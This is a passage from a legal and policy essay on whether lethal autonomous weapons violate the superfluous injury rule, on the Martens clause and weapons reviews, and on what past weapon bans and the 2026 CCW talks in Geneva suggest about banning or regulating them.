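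Showing that autonomy causes the fear is difficult. Artillery, snipers and remotely piloted drones also terrify soldiers, and frightening an enemy into retreat has a military purpose. A soldier under fire may not know whether a person or software chose the target. Crootof cites conflicting reports about a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, to show that outsiders struggle to tell what a system can do by itself. A weapon's reputation could still cause distress, but a reviewer would need evidence that this distress was worse than the fear other weapons cause and served no military purpose.

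### Dignity and the Martens clause

Other critics object to machines making the decision to kill. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay published in 2012 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud argued that people have a right not to be killed on the decision of machines. Crootof cites this essay as a contrary view to the same-bullet argument, along with Wendell Wallach, who considers it evil in itself to let machines make life-or-death decisions. Heyns (2017), who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argues that the right to dignity matters in addition to whether machines can follow the targeting rules. In the ICRC blog post *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a Nigerian aid worker sets aside accuracy and reliability and argues that a decision to kill requires a conscience.

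None of this makes the wound worse. A supporter of the dignity argument could reply that the authentic French text of the Hague Regulations refers to superfluous *maux*, or harms, which might include an affront to dignity. This too is an inference, and it fits the rule poorly, because a large enough military advantage could then justify the affront. People who believe no machine should ever decide to kill cannot want that result.

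Gubrud states that existing law cannot supply the objection to autonomous weapons because the threat is new, and proposes new principles instead. Gubrud presents them as an expansion of the older principle of humanity, which forbids needless cruelty. This argument for new law does not depend on Article 35(2).

Some critics look for a legal basis in the Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty applies, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Ulgen explains that it originally settled a dispute over resistance fighters in occupied territory. Ulgen reads the clause broadly, as now requiring states to assess any new weapon against the interests of humanity, even if no treaty mentions it. The International Court of Justice, in its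 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, called the clause an effective way to address rapid changes in military technology.

Schmitt and Thurnher treat the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and see none here because the ordinary rules already apply. Crootof adds that lawyers usually cite the clause to support other legal arguments, and questions the evidence about public conscience. In a 2013 survey, 68% of Americans who had an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. But the survey asked about "completely autonomous" weapons without mentioning any built-in limits, and people might answer differently about a gun restricted to a fenced border strip. Critics can still read the clause broadly, but a state that accepted their reading would be adding a separate test of humanity, and the injury under Article 35(2) would be no greater.

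### Why most objections concern civilians

Human Rights Watch called for a ban in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. Schmitt's *A Reply to the Critics* (2013) observes that the report does not mention the superfluous injury rule, and suggests that this is because autonomy is unlikely to raise the issue. The report's main concern was that machines would mistake civilians for soldiers. If the sentry gun shoots a farmer, the attack is wrong because the farmer is a civilian, even if the wound is ordinary. The rule of distinction covers that mistake, and the rule of proportionality covers excessive harm to civilians near a lawful target.

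These rules can make a weapon unlawful per se, but lawyers disagree about how badly it has to perform. Schmitt and Thurnher consider a weapon unlawful only if an army could not use it in any circumstances without putting civilians at excessive risk. Even a system that cannot recognise civilians passes this test, because an army could use it against tanks in a remote desert. The ICRC asks whether an army can use the weapon lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A system that works in the desert could therefore pass the first test but fail the second if an army buys it for fighting in cities. The ICRC's test is closer to how a reviewer examines injuries, because that review also starts with the weapon's expected use.

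On proportionality, Crootof thinks a commander can judge the likely harm to civilians in advance if the weapon will strike soon after launch and within known limits. A commander cannot do this for a long mission in unfamiliar surroundings, and in 2015 Crootof considered autonomous weapons unlawful for such missions.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban all autonomous weapons aimed at people, partly because a soldier may surrender or be wounded between the weapon's activation and its strike. Yet its 2026 position paper mentions the superfluous injury rule in only one sentence, which confirms that the rule applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. The paper also leaves ethics and the Martens clause outside its scope. The paper's legal case relies mainly on the rules about whom and what a party may attack.

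### Weapons reviews of autonomous systems

Reviewers can draw on decades of medical evidence about the injuries bullets cause, but the software needs different tests. Those listed in the ICRC's paper cover how well the target profile matches the legal definition of a military objective, how accurate the sensors and the strike are, and how reliable the software is. These tests show what the weapon will hit. To apply Article 35(2) as well, a reviewer would need to know where on the body the gun aims, how many shots it fires and what it does when a person falls. That requirement is an inference from the arguments about aim and wounded soldiers.

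Some reviews may not examine the software at all. Ulgen reports that some states exclude "platforms" from their reviews because they do not regard them as weapons, citing American definitions and a 2011 British doctrine note as examples. If a state treats autonomy as a feature of the platform, the distinction between weapon and platform that protects autonomous weapons under Article 35(2) could also exclude their targeting software from legal review. Ulgen argues that Article 36 covers autonomous systems because they are both weapons and means of warfare. McClelland's broad view of what equipment a review should cover would also include them.

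Machine learning makes a single review less reliable, because a system that keeps learning after activation may behave differently in use than it did when the reviewer tested it. Ulgen therefore wants reviews to continue after a weapon enters service. The ICRC goes further and considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. It reaches a similar conclusion about complex swarms, whose collective behaviour a commander may be able to forecast only as probabilities.

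If a system chose its own munition, its software would come back within Article 35(2). This is an inference from the same-bullet argument, which assumes that the bullet stays the same whoever selects the target. Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous weapons could judge how much force is appropriate, though it makes this point in a discussion of human rights.

Suppose a gun turret carries ordinary bullets to use against soldiers and explosive rounds to use against vehicles, and its software picks between them. An army may use each type against its intended target. But if the software mistakes one soldier in ten for a vehicle, the turret's design will regularly cause it to fire explosive rounds at people. The treaty specifies no error rate at which these injuries become part of the weapon's "nature", so the reviewer would have to set one. An army could avoid the problem by loading only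 ammunition that is lawful against people, or by requiring a soldier to approve every explosive round.

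## What past bans suggest about banning or regulating autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written in 2015 with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, used the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. It asked CCW delegates for a pre-emptive ban, one agreed before anyone has used the weapon in war. It argued that both kinds of weapon went against the principles behind the Martens clause, threatened civilians, were likely to spread, had an unclear legal status and could be banned without restricting legitimate uses of the technology.

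Uncertainty about existing law is one of the strongest parallels between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Before 1995, India and Sweden thought existing law already forbade blinding lasers, while Argentina saw a gap in the law, but all three wanted a protocol. Sweden argued in 1994 that a general principle is not enough when governments need a definite answer about a new weapon. Lawyers disagree in much the same way about autonomous weapons, and a treaty could settle the question even if they never agree on what existing law says.

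The argument that blinding lasers would spread appealed to self-interest, since an army could conclude that it would be safer if nobody had them. Experts at the 1991 Red Cross meeting expected rich countries to keep their lead in these weapons for 20 or 30 years at most, and the Red Cross later warned that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. In July 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics experts made a similar prediction about autonomous weapons, which need no expensive or scarce materials. The comparison works for cost but less well for military usefulness, since the Pentagon had found no military need for blinding.

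Human Rights Watch admitted that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons might revolutionise it, but argued that this difference made a pre-emptive ban more pressing. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, objected that this argument ignores how the difference affects states' willingness to give up the weapon. The objection is sound. A weapon's danger is a reason to want a ban, but a precedent is supposed to show that states will agree to one, and they give up minor weapons more easily than revolutionary ones.

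### What makes a ban likely to succeed

Watts approached the question through the history of thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison and the crossbow to cluster munitions and nuclear arms. For each, Watts looked at what states had proposed, what they had disagreed about and what had stopped them from accepting limits. General principles such as the superfluous injury rule turned out to be too vague to predict which weapons states would restrict. Watts therefore looked for qualities in the weapons themselves that make them "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant", and named six:

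- **Effectiveness:** states give up a weapon more readily if it works poorly.
- **Novelty:** a ban is easier if the weapon resembles others and negotiators understand its effects.
- **Deployment:** a ban is harder once armed forces have the weapon in service.
- **Medical compatibility:** a ban is easier if doctors cannot treat the wounds.
- **Disruptiveness:** a ban is harder if the weapon could upset the military or social order.
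- **Notoriety:** a ban is easier if the public finds the weapon abhorrent.

States have little time to ban a weapon pre-emptively, because they have to act after its effects have become clear but before armies adopt it. Blinding lasers met both conditions in 1995. Decades of experience with laser rangefinders had shown what a beam does to the eye, and the purpose-built weapons were close to mass production but had not yet reached it.

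Crootof drew eight traits of successful bans from a similar history. Two of them, ineffectiveness and superfluous injury, overlap closely with Watts's criteria, and a third, public concern, resembles his criterion of notoriety. The other five are that the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, that armies can achieve the same end by other means, that states have regulated something similar before, that the ban is clear and narrow, and that enough states are committed to it.

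Crootof later merged the two sets into a list of twelve traits. She credited Watts with seven, although his 2015 article names six. The seventh may be whether others can identify violations, which is on the combined list but in neither original set. The table applies the twelve traits to both weapons, following Crootof's 2015 assessments. Asterisks mark inferences from the history of blinding lasers where Crootof did not give an explicit assessment.

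| Trait that favours a ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | Partly: useful, but not uniquely so | No: uniquely effective at some tasks |
| Other means available | Yes: lasers that dazzle temporarily | No, where people are too slow or would die |
| Familiar and well understood | Yes | No |
| Related earlier regulation | General rules only* | No |
| Unlikely to be disruptive | Yes* | No |
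| Not yet in service | Yes | No |
| Causes superfluous injury | Probably | Not necessarily |
| Inherently indiscriminate | No* | No |
| Notorious, with active campaigners | Yes | Yes |
| Enough state commitment | Yes, by late 1995* | No |
| Clear and narrow ban | Yes | No: no agreed definition |
| Violations identifiable | Partly* | No |

Crootof found only one factor that favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, the activity of campaigners, and concluded that these weapons have more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states tried and failed to ban, than with blinding lasers.

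### How much the injury matters

Crootof thinks that an allegation of superfluous injury does little to improve a ban's chances unless it arouses public concern, whereas Watts thinks that a weapon is easier to regulate if it causes wounds that medicine cannot treat.

The ban on blinding lasers fits both views, because surgeons could not repair the eye and the Red Cross campaign used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War to shock the public. The ban on non-detectable fragments fits Watts's view better, because states agreed to it in 1980 without a comparable public campaign. But few armies wanted plastic fragments, so low military value explains that ban at least as well.

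Neither view helps the campaign against autonomous weapons much. A weapon's autonomy does not change the wound it causes, so doctors can treat the wound just as well. Campaigners have to raise public concern about something else, such as the danger to civilians or the idea of a machine deciding to kill.

### Few cases and many traits

Crootof's historical appendix covers nine weapons or methods of war, fewer than the twelve traits on the combined list. With so few cases, many different lists would fit the past equally well. Neither writer gives the traits weights, so a reader cannot tell whether strong public concern can outweigh high military value. Several traits also measure nearly the same thing. Armies want weapons that are effective, hard to replace, disruptive and already in service, so counting these four traits separately makes the case against a ban look stronger than it is. Another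 trait, state commitment, comes close to restating the outcome that the list should predict.

Watts held that a weapon's qualities explain much, but not all, of how efforts to ban it turn out. He described states' enthusiasm for particular bans as sporadic and at times seemingly capricious.

Anti-personnel landmines are a difficult case for both writers because more than 160 states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans them, even though armies had used them for decades and they were cheap and useful for holding ground. Other traits favoured the ban, since soldiers and children alike can set off a mine, and a large campaign made the victims widely known. The writers' lists include considerations for and against a ban but give no way to predict which will prevail.

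The later history of the mine ban is closer to what Watts and Crootof would expect, because many of the states with the greatest use for mines have stayed out or left. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, because they feared a Russian attack.

Mines also cast doubt on one entry in the table. Crootof wrote that autonomous weapons have no history of related regulation, but mines fit the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, and under that definition most states have already banned one kind that targets people. Crootof's own definition is narrower. It requires a weapon to act on conclusions drawn from information it has gathered, which probably excludes a simple pressure mine.

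The history of chemical weapons shows that the prospects for banning a weapon can change. At The Hague in 1899, most states agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American delegate, opposed the ban, remarking that people had called every new weapon barbarous but armies had adopted them anyway. The First World War seemed to prove him right, as both sides used gas on a large scale. Yet states banned its use again in 1925, and in 1993 they agreed a treaty that also bans possession and provides for inspections. Nearly every state has joined that treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

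Armies had used gas to thoroughly disruptive effect before the lasting bans came. By then it had become more notorious and less useful, since masks and protective suits reduced its effect on a prepared army. An assessment of autonomous weapons made in 2015 could therefore become outdated in either direction, as armies learn what the weapons can do and how to defend against them.

### A framework treaty

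Crootof was pessimistic about a ban on autonomous weapons but argued that states may regulate weapons they refuse to prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons. She favored a new framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and a process for further talks. States then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. She suggested that the first protocols address accountability and proliferation.

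This would let states start with the easier questions and return to the harder ones once they understood the technology better. But governments might sign the general treaty and never agree on a protocol that limits what they can do. The CCW has the same structure, so a new framework would help mainly if it had different members or voting rules. As a fallback, Crootof agreed with Human Rights Watch that the CCW should set up an expert group, and she wanted industry and campaigners to take part as well as governments.

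### The talks in Geneva

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013. Human Rights Watch hoped that in December 2016 they would agree on a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and that they would finish it within one or two years. Instead, they set up an expert group, which was still discussing the weapons a decade later.

In 2023 CCW members told the group to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text", a draft revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the number of countries holding that view above 70 a year later.

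The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The news agency AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries had agreed on wording that defines the weapons. This was progress on one of the twelve traits, since Crootof had counted the lack of a definition against a ban. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report understated the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

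The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week. Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 members, but it decides by consensus, so in practice each member has a veto.

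Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30, "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone, and states had only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

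Løvold supports a treaty, but Reuters described the result in similar terms. Its report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, also lists Israel among the opponents and says the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will bind states. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility", with a short deadline.

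Russia and the United States maintain that existing law is sufficient. China's position is harder to classify because it supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 working paper, but defined them as weapons that are all of the following: lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. A state could therefore avoid the ban by adding a way to stop the weapon after launch.

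In August, Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated the organisation's call for binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Support looks broader at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and resolutions are not binding. The Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In the committee that votes first, the count was 161 to 3 in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and 156 to 5 in 2025, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The figure for October 2026 was 163 states in favour, according to the title of *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

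Support for a treaty is weaker than these votes suggest. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations", and voting for that commits a government to much less than the binding instrument that about 100 states supported in Geneva would.

### The superfluous injury rule in the draft

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, restated the superfluous injury rule for lethal autonomous weapons. The same sentence prohibited using any that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. The draft also repeated the Martens clause. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version from June 2026, before the final report in September.

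This provision would add little to existing law, because the rule already binds every state. A binding version would stop a government from arguing that the rule does not apply to autonomous weapons, but hardly any government argues this. It might also make it harder for a weapons reviewer to approve the ammunition and ignore where the software aims the weapon, because the provision applies the test to the autonomous system. That is an inference from the wording, and a careful reviewer could reach the same result under Article 35(2).

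The ICRC (2026) made a similar criticism of the later draft report in August, when it proposed additions so that the text would not "merely restate" the law. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", wording close to the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Another would limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Other targets, such as a building that soldiers are using, may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Earlier versions of the chair's text had included this limit.

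A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do better on Crootof's list than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Its scope would be clearer, and most systems already in service would remain legal because they attack missiles, radars and ships. Violations would still be hard to identify from outside.

### The predictions and the outcome

Eleven years after Crootof's assessment, states have not banned autonomous weapons, and the main military powers still oppose a ban. The combined list suggested this outcome, but that is weak evidence for the method. Most proposals to ban a useful weapon fail, so someone without any list could have made the same prediction.

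Crootof had the more hopeful expectation that states might accept regulation where they refused a ban, but this has not happened either. In November, Russia objected to "restrictions" as well as "prohibitions". The traits that make armies want to keep a weapon also seem to make them resist limits on its use.

Some of the obstacles that Crootof identified have since grown stronger. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. The article treats drones and autonomous weapons as much the same, although people still steer many drones and choose their targets. But an army that already depends on drones has a strong reason to let software take over when the enemy jams the radio link.

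Watts's criteria and Crootof's traits omit the forum's voting rules, which mattered a great deal in November. But the consensus rule alone does not explain the failure, because states adopted the blinding laser protocol under the same rule. The United States dropped its objections to that protocol in 1995, once it had decided that it did not need the weapon. The consensus rule therefore stops a treaty only when a state wants the weapon enough to block the treaty.

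States that want a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly ready to do this if the CCW remains blocked. Much depends on whether the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce anything. A treaty agreed outside the CCW would probably lack Russia, the United States and Israel at first. Its effect on them would depend on whether it made the weapons disreputable enough that even non-members hesitated to use them.
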